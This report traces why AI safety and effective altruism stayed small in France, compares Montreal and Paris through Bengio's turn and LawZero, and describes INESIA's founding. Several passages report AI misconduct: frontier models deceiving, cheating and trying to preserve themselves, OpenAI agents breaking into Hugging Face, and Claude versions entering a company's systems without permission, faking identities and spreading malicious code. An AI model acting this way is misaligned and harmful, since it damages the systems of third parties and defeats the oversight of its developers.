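The gap between Britain and France used to be far wider. *2014 Survey Results* lists 116 LessWrong readers in Britain and 15 in France, a ratio of nearly eight to one between countries of similar size. By 2024 the ratio was less than two to one. The number of French respondents fell from 15 to 12 over that period, and France's share of all respondents rose from 1.0% to 4.4% only because the survey lost most of its respondents elsewhere.

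Altruisme Efficace France, the national association, is also small. According to its *EA Summit 2025 Paris retrospective*, the association has the equivalent of 1.6 full-time paid organisers, 1,500 newsletter subscribers and 140 active members on its online chat. Its yearly retreat attracts just over 60 people. Depending on how strictly one counts involvement, these figures put the movement's size at roughly 60 to 1,500 people.

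The association's largest event was a summit in Paris in September 2025, with 217 participants. Their fees raised €3,978, or 9.9% of the expenses, so the day cost about €40,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main international organisation, funded the series of summits that included this one.

### An early meeting with the safety community

French public bodies were in contact with the AI safety community before most of these groups existed. The Future Society, a think tank started at Harvard with a French co-founder, ran a seven-month online debate on governing AI in 2017 and 2018. Its *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists as partners the data protection authority CNIL, the French Digital Council, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

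The debate took place in five languages and had 2,200 participants, who spent 2,525 hours on it, or a little over an hour each. The organisers counted more than 3,300 contributions, but about 2,000 were votes and only 1,291 were written proposals.

The Future Society concluded that anxieties about losing control of AI "merit careful consideration by the global AI community". It also wrote that machine intelligence was evolving toward "general or super intelligence", and that people needed to discuss humanity's place in such a world. It took these ideas more seriously than Villani, who dismissed the Singularity as a myth. But its summary treats fear of losing control largely as an obstacle to public acceptance, as the 2017 parliamentary report had, and blames films for misleading the public about AI.

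The French Digital Council also supplied members of Villani's mission, so the people shaping French AI policy had a way to learn about the safety community's arguments, even if they never used it. The contact was too brief and too broad to create a lasting group of French researchers, and a participant who left worried about loss of control would have had few places in France to pursue that concern.

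### Language and wealth

Language is the most obvious explanation, because nearly all of the two movements' writing is in English. Until recently, the only book in French on effective altruism was a translation of one by the philosopher Peter Singer. *Effective altruism in French*, the forum's index of French material, lists a project announced in February 2023 to translate more.

But Germans and the Dutch also have to read about the movement in a second language. In 2022, English-speaking OECD countries had 4.03 survey respondents per million inhabitants, compared with 2.96 in other OECD countries. That is a difference of about a third, while Britain has more than twice as many respondents per head as France. The OECD comparison leaves out countries with very few respondents, so it probably understates the effect of language. The Dutch also tend to speak better English than the French, so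 they are an imperfect test of that effect.

The gap between France and Britain is smaller on LessWrong than in the survey of effective altruists. A language barrier should have the opposite effect, because LessWrong is entirely in English and its posts are often long and technical, while effective altruism has French events and a French association. Language probably discourages some beginners, but it is less of an obstacle for the engineers and researchers AI safety groups most want to recruit.

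Wealth may matter more than language, though it receives less attention. In an analysis in *Number of EAs per capita by country*, GDP per head predicts most of the variation between countries. France is the poorest of the five countries in the table, so one would expect it to rank low. But it is only slightly poorer than Britain, which has more effective altruists than its wealth predicts, probably in part because the movement's early institutions were in Oxford. Comparing France with Britain therefore makes France look more unusual than it is.

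### The state and private giving

A second common explanation is that the French pay taxes and expect the state to solve problems, so private charity seems less important. But Norway has an even stronger tradition of public provision, and in 2020 it had at least three times as many effective altruists per head as France, based on at least 30 respondents in a population of 5.4 million.

France also has plenty of private giving. Fondation de France reports that it and the 974 smaller foundations it hosts gave €453 million to 13,000 projects in 2025. About €72 million of that, or 16%, went to international projects. Any of these foundations could fund an AI safety group if its donor wanted to.

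Tax rules also encourage donations, but only to some charities. Mieux Donner, a French organisation that recommends especially effective charities, explains that donors can deduct 66% of a gift from their tax, up to a limit, so a €100 gift costs them €34. The charity must be registered in France or elsewhere in the European Economic Area. When Mieux Donner launched, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, was the only charity it recommended that qualified.

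Under the same rule, a French donor who gives €100 to a safety research charity in London or Berkeley pays the full €100, nearly three times the cost of giving the same amount to an eligible French charity. This could reduce donations, but it can't explain why so few people attend meetings or answer surveys.

### Grandes écoles and engineers

Effective altruism spread largely through student groups, which are hard to sustain in a small grande école. The École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris has only about 2,000 students on site. When its effective altruism club restarted in 2022, it had trouble attracting the eight or so people needed for a meeting to feel like a group. The organiser recruited from other schools in the same university and ended up with ten members, four or five of whom came to a typical session.

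The standard advice for such clubs also assumed that students had time to read. Hardly anyone at ENS did the reading, so the organiser put the material into dense presentations, held each session twice a week and added debates and exercises. The club had also lost the previous year's most committed members to another organisation with similar concerns, and in a small school two or three departures can nearly close a club. These problems could arise without much opposition to effective altruism.

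Engineering education itself is harder to blame. According to a participant in *Number of EAs per capita by country*, the main source of recruits in Norway is the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, where the group has been active for ten years. The movement attracts engineers in France too. Mieux Donner advised similar organisations to hire communications specialists for communications work, "not engineers".

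A career in public service may still be more attractive than one in a small charity, particularly to students whom the state already pays. But French effective altruists have not avoided charities. Among countries with at least 30 respondents, Rethink Priorities found that Canada and France had the highest proportions working at non-profits. The French sample was small, and its respondents were presumably among the keenest.

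### Philosophy and California

Many French people associate utilitarianism, the view that the best action is whichever does the most good overall, with cold calculation. European organisers have described France, Italy and Spain as unusually hostile to effective altruism for this reason. The ENS organiser avoided some of the movement's usual vocabulary, left donations out of the sessions and reassured members that they didn't have to agree with Singer.

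Germany fits the explanation based on philosophical tradition poorly. Its most famous moral philosopher, Immanuel Kant, was not a utilitarian, and its universities have their own traditions that owe little to Oxford, yet it had more effective altruists per head than France in 2020. Italy and Spain fit better, but they are also poorer than France, so wealth would predict smaller movements there too.

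Organisers in France seem to have met less hostility than they expected. After a year of promoting effective giving, Mieux Donner reported that the movement's ideas were "less controversial than we imagined". The ENS careers office offered the club's organiser paid work advising students on careers that do good, even after hearing the term "effective altruism". These cases mostly concern charity and careers, and academics who welcome those topics might be less receptive to a seminar on human extinction.

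Hostility to California, as an explanation, faces a similar objection, because effective altruism took hold in Germany, where people also criticize American technology. In 2010, about 244,000 German households asked Google to blur their homes on Street View, its collection of street photographs. In France, Yann LeCun has attacked effective altruism as toxic, and the movement's ties to American AI companies give its critics an easy target. But its Californian reputation may matter more in AI policy, where French officials want to compete with American companies, than in a student's decision to join a club.

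### Money or organisers?

A movement may not need large grants to attract members, although scarce grants would explain a small staff. Estonia, with just over a million inhabitants, has by far the most effective altruists for its size and wealth. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, is one of the AI safety community's largest donors, but a participant in the forum discussion wrote that he had not directly given large amounts to build the movement in Estonia. An organiser there attributed its success to luck, saying that a small country happened to find a few active people early and that they persuaded members to fill in the survey.

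The Netherlands shows how fast a movement can grow. Its share of survey respondents rose from at most 4% in 2020 to 5.8% in 2024, and Dutch language and philosophy cannot have changed much in those four years. Survey shares can also rise because organisers remind people to answer, but this also depends on a country having organisers.

France has very few paid organizers, and the Paris summit took about 478 hours of paid work. That is nearly a fifth of a year's working time for 1.6 employees, although outside help did some of it. The summit attracted more interest than the association could easily turn into membership. The staff didn't know half the participants, and the association had to turn some latecomers away, but the newsletter gained only a handful of extra subscribers and applications for the next retreat fell slightly.

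EA France held that summit entirely in French. It covered AI but left out biological risks because the organisers couldn't find enough speakers who knew both the subject and the movement's principles. For the next EA Summit, on 5 December 2026, they planned sessions in French and English, partly so that French members could meet people from the English-speaking community.

Limited funding is part of the explanation, since more money would pay for more organisers. It is also partly a result of the movements' small size, because funders prefer groups that have already shown results. A country with few early organisers can therefore stay behind for years even if people there are not especially resistant to the ideas.

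### The safety groups that did form

Some of the most successful French groups put AI safety ahead of the effective altruist label. EffiSciences began in 2022 around the écoles normales supérieures to direct scientists towards serious global problems. *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) describes the group's most successful ways of bringing people into AI safety and gives advice to organisers elsewhere.

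One of these activities was ML4Good, an intensive residential course for people who know some programming and want to work on AI safety. It later became a separate organisation and ran courses in other countries, offering people there the kind of route into the safety community that French students had struggled to find only a few years earlier.

The 2023 post lists three authors and five people who helped them. At least three of the eight later led organisations in France. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie became head of CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, which teaches the subject and advises policymakers. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which assesses how well AI companies manage risk and contributes to technical standards. Tom David set up a policy group on general-purpose AI.

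In September 2025, CeSIA and The Future Society helped to organise an international appeal for "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. The Future Society, a think tank, had brought French public bodies together with the Future of Life Institute in 2017. In CeSIA, it now had a French partner that specialised in AI safety.

These groups are still a small base for a national research field. Courses can introduce students to alignment within days, but they don't solve the shortage of supervisors. Funding is another weakness, since a French group that wants a specialised grant will probably have to apply abroad.

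### Did the talent leave?

Some French effective altruists moved abroad, and not only to London and California. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, the largest migration flows went to the United States and Britain, and 34.1% of respondents in Britain had come from another country. In Switzerland the proportion was 62%, with Germany the largest source and France the second. For a French speaker, Geneva or Lausanne offers higher pay and an established effective altruism movement without a change of language.

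Emigration is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Even if half of all French effective altruists had moved abroad, their return would raise France to at most 1.7 respondents per million on the table's measure, still below Britain and about half the Dutch figure. There was also no general flight of French AI talent. Asterès found that hardly anyone who had left Facebook's Paris laboratory had left the country.

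Even a few departures could still do damage. A movement with 1.6 paid organisers loses much of its capacity if one of them takes a job in London, and a safety researcher who moves to Berkeley can't supervise a doctorate in Paris. Ségerie, Campos and David instead built organisations in France, which gave later students a reason to stay.

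## Why did Montreal and Paris diverge on catastrophic risk?

Until the end of 2022, scientists and officials in Montreal described the dangers of AI in much the same way as those in Paris. Montreal now has a large non-profit laboratory for AI safety, and its best-known scientist, Yoshua Bengio, has urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. Much of the difference is due to Bengio, who changed his mind about these dangers over the winter and spring of 2023.

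### What the cities shared

Bengio was born in Paris in 1964 (digidai, 2025, *The Montreal Pivot*). In the 1990s he worked with Yann LeCun on the neural networks that read American cheques. He teaches at the French-language Université de Montréal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Canada's 2017 AI strategy funded Mila and two other institutes, two years before the French state chose its four AI institutes. Google, Facebook and DeepMind opened laboratories in both Montreal and Paris.

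In 2018 the Canadian and French governments together proposed an international panel on AI, inspired by the one on climate change. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft of the terms, committed participants to "human-centric" AI grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity and innovation. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in 2020 with expert centres in Montreal and Paris. Bengio led its working group on responsible AI until 2022, at first with Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University.

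### Five hundred people and seven texts

Montreal's main statement on AI ethics, the Montréal Declaration, came from a public consultation. The Université de Montréal opened the consultation in November 2017 with a draft based on seven values, including well-being, privacy and democracy. According to the Declaration's account, more than 500 citizens, experts and others then discussed the draft in 15 workshops over three months. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac told Canadian members of parliament that the organisers had held more than 20 public events in eight months, some in Paris and Brussels (openparliament.ca). The Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* also lists a retreat where about 50 trade unionists discussed how AI would change work.

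The university published the final Montreal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in December 2018. Under one of its ten principles, prudence, developers should anticipate the harm their systems could do. They should also avoid publishing an algorithm if misuse is likely and would endanger public safety, which LeCun and Hugging Face would find hard to accept. But the declaration was mostly about fairness, privacy and democratic control.

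A survey that accompanied the declaration shows how close Montreal was to Paris. *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l’IA* (Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne, 2018) compared seven texts. Two were French, the Villani report and the CNIL's report on algorithms. Another was the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference. Gibert and his colleagues extracted 230 recommendations and often found it hard to detect sharp contrasts between the texts. The Villani report gave the most space to the environment, and both French reports tended to treat data as a common good.

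Gibert and colleagues also remarked that all this was far from the "considérations existentielles" (existential considerations) in Nick Bostrom's books. That is a strange description of the Asilomar principles, since five of the 23 concern the long term and one of these calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Gibert and colleagues list long-term issues among Asilomar's themes but never discuss them. This may be partly because they sorted every recommendation under the draft declaration's seven values, where a warning about human extinction had no obvious place. Villani had called the Singularity a myth, whereas in Montreal the subject dropped out of the discussion.

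### "Looking the other way"

Bengio knew the arguments for catastrophic risk well before he accepted them. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood it intellectually, but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and carried on, "somehow looking the other way". He was glad that other people studied safety.

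When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its basic design had probably not changed. He had also spent more than two years on his own method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, so he had an idea of how the remaining gap might close. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

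He also came to think that human-level systems would quickly become superhuman, because computers share knowledge much faster than people do. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so dictating the 7 billion parameters of Mistral's first model, at one byte each, would take about 45 years. A fast internet connection can copy them in a minute. He saw that people could easily turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals online. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, began reading more safety research, and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

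Bengio's 2023 essay describes a gradual shift, but his later accounts are simpler. In a 2026 letter, he writes that the "cognitive dissonance became too much" when ChatGPT came out. The essay may simplify his past too. In it, he says he had never asked whether some knowledge could be dangerous, yet Bengio (2018) had written in *The Montréal Declaration* that people can exploit new knowledge for harmful purposes. But TIME, which interviewed him in August 2023, also describes a winter and spring of adjustment, so the timing at least seems reliable.

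Bengio changed his view largely because he came to expect the problem sooner. Like LeCun in 2016, he had thought it could wait for decades, but ChatGPT convinced him that it could not wait much longer. LeCun concluded from the same chatbot that language models were a dead end.

Bengio kept his earlier concerns, and told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety was a false one. In November 2023 he agreed to lead what became the *International AI Safety Report*. It reviews the evidence without recommending policies, and its first full edition, in January 2025, described wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. Chairing the report gave Bengio an official role in a debate that French officials still called hypothetical.

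### LawZero

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that began inside Mila with more than 15 researchers. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says he founded it because of evidence that frontier models deceive, cheat, hack and try to preserve themselves. LawZero's main project, "Scientist AI", is a system meant to understand the world and answer questions about it truthfully, without pursuing goals of its own.

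Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes using a Scientist AI to monitor agents. For example, if an agent that runs a hospital's computers is about to delete old files to free storage, the Scientist AI first estimates the probability that the deletion will cause serious harm. If the estimate is above a limit that people have set, the system blocks the deletion. LeCun's design also has a model of the world and guardrails, but it uses them to choose its own actions.

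The scheme depends on the estimates being honest and accurate in situations nobody has tested. An excellent predictor could also help someone do harm, since they could ask it which of their plans would work. Bengio now thinks he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the guarantees would hold in practice. They also suspect Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.

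LawZero's initial funding came from donors, many of them in the AI safety community. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) puts the total at about $30 million. LawZero (2025) lists Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had grown "by a big margin".

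In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to LawZero (2026). The full amount would be over US$200 million, about seven times what the first donors gave and more than twice what the French state gave PEPR IA, its main programme of fundamental AI research, for six years. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada. The two governments are now the largest announced funders of LawZero, which chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from "market and government pressures".

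Later that month Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council on the year's AI incidents. In October he published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In the letter, Bengio (2026) admits that he fell for "motivated reasoning" for years, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He asks people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, where he says safety work sometimes gives way to shipping the next model.

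Bengio acknowledges in his letter that company staff have one good reason to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. A few days before the letter appeared, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, which suggests that people inside can sometimes stop a release. If the most worried employees leave, the next such decision will fall to colleagues who worry less. Bengio is also recruiting, since he describes LawZero in the letter as short of people, and his view of motivated reasoning applies to that as well.

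### Doubters at Mila

Bengio did not persuade all his colleagues. In July 2023 three researchers affiliated with Mila, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, joined a Google researcher in criticising that year's open letters on extinction. In interviews that September, they said they considered a takeover by rogue AI unlikely in the near future. They did not deny the risk and were happy for people to study it, but they objected to making it a global priority.

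Richards argued that politicians remember only a few points from any meeting, so if one is extinction, they may forget that current models are too biased to use for mortgage decisions. Sridhar worried that safety researchers focused too much on mathematics and rogue AI and too little on misuse. Richards also thought that recent converts had overreacted to their surprise at the latest models, which fairly describes how Bengio changed his mind.

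Richards compared AI forecasters to palaeontologists voting on the colour of a dinosaur. Averaging their guesses gives a precise number, but none of them knows the answer. This is a good reason to distrust a figure like "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", but a weaker reason to give the risk low priority, because a wrong guess about a dinosaur's colour does no harm. In his essay, Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

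Richards compared the evidence on AI to the evidence on climate in the 1970s, and said he would make safety a priority if it came to resemble climate science around 2000. The interviews took place nearly three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the three may see things differently now. They are also too few, and too obviously chosen for their doubts, to show what most of Mila thinks. But their complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is familiar from Paris. They hoped both camps could agree on audits, interpretable systems and a ban on autonomous weapons, and Villani's team had made proposals on all three.

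### Testing the explanations

The table compares the two cities. Its last row counts signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, again without company staff.

| | Montreal | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed AI institute | Mila | PRAIRIE |
| Early texts on AI ethics | Montreal Declaration (2018) | CNIL report (2017), Villani report (2018) |
| Global Partnership on AI | Expert centre | Expert centre |
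| Turing Award winner with most local influence | Bengio, who lives there | LeCun, who lives in New York |
| His new organisation | LawZero, a non-profit for safety | AMI Labs, a company building world models |
| National language-model company | Cohere, in Toronto | Mistral AI |
| Signatories per million inhabitants | 0.9 (Canada) | 0.09 (France) |

Yoshua Bengio's influence is the explanation that best fits the dates. Little separated the two cities before he changed his mind about catastrophic risk, and LawZero grew directly out of that change. He also had his own institute, Mila, which housed LawZero, became its operating partner and supplied many of its researchers. LeCun's laboratory in Paris belonged to Meta, so even if he had become alarmed, he could not have turned it into a safety institute without the company's consent. But Bengio's influence can't explain all the Canadian signatories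 in the table, because many were at Geoffrey Hinton's university in Toronto.

Montreal was also closer to American funders. Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2.4 million in 2017 for research on the risks of advanced AI, and Bengio's 2023 essay thanks two safety researchers, David Krueger and Sören Mindermann. But he had the money and the contacts for years without becoming seriously worried. LeCun debated Russell in public in 2019 and was not persuaded either. These connections probably mattered more after 2023, when Bengio needed people who knew the subject and, within two years, donors to fund a laboratory. A French scientist who became worried in spring 2023 would have had to look abroad for both.

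A national champion is a weaker explanation for the divergence than it might seem, because Canada has one too, Cohere. In November 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) mentioned support for LawZero and Cohere in the same sentence. Cohere had just merged with the German company Aleph Alpha. Germany is an even better test because it sided with France against binding rules for foundation models in 2023, when Aleph Alpha was its own champion, but helped fund LawZero three years later. A government can evidently support both a language-model company and safety research. But funding research is easier than accepting rules that might slow the company down, so these examples do little to weaken the case that Mistral hardened France's position on regulation.

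Canadian policy mostly followed the scientists' warnings. Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024, more than a year after Bengio and Hinton began warning of extinction. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said when he announced the money for LawZero that it would strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and make AI safe "on Canadian terms". French ministers give much the same reason for buying from Mistral. Older policies may have mattered more. Canadian public bodies funded research on neural networks when few others would, which helped keep Bengio and Hinton in the country.

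Chance explains much of the divergence. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, changed their minds about catastrophic risk in 2023, and both lived in Canada. Bengio was born in Paris, and if he had spent his career there, the safety laboratory might have been in Paris instead of Montreal.

The comparison weakens the case for attributing French scepticism to language or to a national way of thinking about science. Researchers in both cities knew the same mathematics, published in English and discussed AI ethics in French, and in 2018 they produced texts that specialists could hardly tell apart. These similarities can't by themselves explain why the cities diverged five years later. Montreal and Paris do differ in ways that could matter. Many Montreal researchers use English every day and are a short flight from American colleagues,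 and Quebec lacks institutions such as the grandes écoles. A cultural explanation would have to rely on differences like these and explain why they had so little effect before 2023.

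## How did the French state come to set up its own AI safety institute?

France set up INESIA largely because other governments were founding AI safety institutes and because the EU's AI Act would require people who could test AI systems. When ministers launched it in January 2025, they talked mostly about trust. By the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies, they described the models themselves as a threat.

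### From Bletchley to Seoul

France, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. That month, French negotiators in Brussels were opposing binding rules for such models. Pouget (2024) observed in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France kept signing international texts about grave threats from AI while playing those threats down.

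Pouget traces this to suspicion of American motives. In 2023 the United States ordered its cloud companies to report foreigners who used their computers to train powerful models. The French AI Commission of 2024 saw the order as an attempt to slow down foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American dominance. Pouget points out that American developers also had to report to their government, which weakens the accusation. But whatever its motives, a government gains an advantage by knowing what every foreign competitor is training.

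South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024 and dropped "safety" from the name. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, mainly through their national institutes. France signed but had no institute. On 23 May, the day after the summit, LNE announced an agreement with Inria on an "AI Evaluation" programme to do research and testing and help apply the EU's new AI law.

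People from the AI safety community were already talking to the officials involved. When CeSIA announced its creation, it wrote that it had close links with LNE, which it expected to set up the nearest French equivalent of a safety institute. CeSIA had also organised round tables with ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and the CNIL, among others. CeSIA had an interest in presenting itself as well connected, but given these contacts, the institute's founders had probably heard the case for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI.

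In December 2024 the national AI coordinator, Guillaume Avrin, reviewed the French strategy. According to ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024), he wrote that France was the only EU member state in the network of safety institutes "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute". But INESIA did not launch until eight weeks later. France seems to have joined the network first and then set up an institute to represent it there.

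### One theme out of five

Safety had been the whole agenda at Bletchley. The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which President Macron chaired with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had five themes: the future of work, innovation, governance, AI for the common good, and trust, which included safety. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, head of the institute's AI programme, presented the summit as a continuation of Bletchley because the safety institutes would use it to compare their tests.

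The French security agencies also took part. ANSSI presented a guide to building trust in AI "through a cyber risk approach", signed by 19 international partners as well as Inria, LNE and PEReN, the small state office of data scientists. The four future members of INESIA had already agreed on a way to describe AI's dangers, borrowed from computer security. ANSSI also ran a crisis exercise, and its *Exercice de crise cyber du Sommet de l'IA* (2025) provides the materials for repeating it.

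About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration. They committed to six priorities, among them narrowing the digital divide, preventing a few companies from dominating the market and making AI environmentally sustainable. "Safe" appears in a list of adjectives with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but didn't repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. The only specific risk they promised to keep working on was to the integrity of information.

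The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. Only Britain and Amodei were complaining that France had neglected the dangers, so the American refusal was not a call for more safety.

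Pouget had set out the best defence of the French approach seven months earlier. He argued that many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about AI itself, so openness and innovation appeal to them more than a discussion of future risks. He also argued that rules made in the name of security may leave the technology in the hands of a few countries. But he warned that France needed its own plan for dealing with the risks and had to show that it wasn't just protecting its own companies. The summit attracted twice as many signatories as Bletchley, but it did less well at providing such a plan, and the signatories agreed on much less about dangerous models.

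### Four bodies and two supervisors

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. It brings together ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN but has no legal personality, so it can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, explains that the aim was to unite the existing bodies without creating a new legal structure. This was quick and cheap, and it gave the institute experienced staff from the start. LNE, for example, had been testing AI systems for more than 15 years. But everyone who works on INESIA's projects is employed by another organisation with other priorities.

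The SGDSN and the DGE lead the institute. The SGDSN is the secretariat that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister, and it includes ANSSI. The DGE is the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. LNE (2025) lists three missions: evaluating how reliable and capable models are, securing advanced models, and supporting regulators.

Le Voyer told Inria that INESIA differs from its foreign counterparts because it works within the AI Act and covers every kind of system the Act regulates, not only the most advanced ones. It would supply measurements and test procedures for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as robustness and cybersecurity. Those articles apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, not to general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises. A French regulator could therefore act if INESIA found that a recruitment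 tool was unreliable, but INESIA would have to persuade the Commission or the developer to act if it found that a frontier model could deceive its overseers.

INESIA's members also take part in joint tests with other countries. In one, Singapore's institute led a group that included France, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The group tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. These included requests for private data or help with crimes, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The results varied between languages, so a developer that tests its safeguards only in English may not know how well they work for French users. An American or British institute has less reason to look for this kind of weakness.

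Inria, LNE and others also planned a public ranking of models on French-language tasks, including questions from the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam. The ethics committee CNPEN had worried in 2023 that models would serve French speakers badly, and the ranking would help test whether they did. It would be useful to a school choosing a chatbot, but a high score would not show that a model refuses to help someone write malware.

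### How INESIA compares with the British institute

Britain started its institute with £100 million in 2023 and by 2025 had given it more than 100 technical staff. INESIA has no employees of its own, so an exact comparison is impossible, but French budget documents give some idea of the scale. According to the Sénat's finance committee, the whole SGDSN was to gain 18 posts in 2026, and its non-salary spending was to rise by €10.2 million. That money also has to pay for protecting state networks and preparing for other crises. INESIA could grow faster than these figures suggest if Inria or LNE assigned more people to it.

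In September 2026 Inria launched a research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) puts its budget at €13.5 million. It seems to be the programme that Inria and LNE had agreed on 28 months earlier. The budget is about an eighth of Britain's initial funding for its institute, and smaller than the £15 million alignment research fund that the British institute announced in 2025. Still, it is the first large French programme described here that focuses mainly on evaluating AI, and it could pay for doctorates in a field where students have struggled to find supervisors.

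| | INESIA | British AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | November 2023 |
| Form | Joint venture of four public bodies | Part of the science and technology ministry |
| Supervision | National security secretariat and economy ministry | Science and technology ministry |
| Staff | Employees of the four bodies | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 |
| Money | State investment plan France 2030; €13.5m for Inria's evaluation programme | £100m at the start |
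| Scope | All systems under the AI Act | Mainly the most advanced models |
| First results | December 2026 | May 2024 |

Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and as trying to gain influence through its expertise in safety. INESIA published its first results on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. The British institute took about six months to publish results and had tested several generations of frontier models before INESIA published any. The delay matters because companies give early access to evaluators whose work they know, which improves those evaluators' next evaluations.

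### The Security Council meets about AI agents

On 23 September 2026, the day after Inria announced its programme, the United Nations Security Council discussed AI at the request of France, which held the Council's presidency that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Dario Amodei took part remotely.

The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained his reasons a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He began with two sets of "particularly serious accidents". One was the July breach at Hugging Face, which he calls a Franco-American platform. In the other, versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and created false identities while trying to spread malicious code. Both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot concluded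 that AI models can act outside the limits their designers intended, and that when they do, they are "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat). He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

Michael Jordan and Yann LeCun blamed the same breach on bad engineering. Barrot's word "accidents" fits that view, but his conclusion is closer to the safety community's, because he sees danger in what the models do as well as in how companies contain them. His point about unknown incidents is also strong, because Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself, and a victim with a weaker security team might never have noticed.

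Barrot's own position had changed a good deal. He was digital minister in November 2023, when France opposed binding duties for developers of foundation models. Three years later he called the Council's meeting the first stage of an "irreversible" international effort at regulation. Of the events in between, he mainly cites the summer's incidents as a reason. He might also find it easier to support rules when the accused companies are American.

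The Security Council was an ambitious choice of forum. It can impose obligations on every country, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto them. Its mandate is international peace and security, so France had to present the incidents as a threat to states. A body that dealt with industrial safety would have asked more about test environments.

### Macron's three priorities

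Macron then held his own meeting on AI safety. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he had invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists to the Élysée, his official residence, on 9 November. About 50 people took part in Paris and online, including heads of government and the leaders of major AI laboratories, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

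Macron wrote afterwards on X that the participants had agreed on three priorities: improving independent, public assessments of the most advanced models, sharing alerts better after serious incidents, and holding developers accountable. He said AI posed "real risks to our collective security". This is the host's own account of the meeting, and such a general agreement commits the participants to very little.

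The second priority would have made the most difference in the summer. If OpenAI had been required to warn other companies when its agents first got onto the internet, Hugging Face could have watched for intruders. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved in the breach. A useful alert system would therefore have to cover unreleased models, and Macron did not specify in his summary whether this one would.

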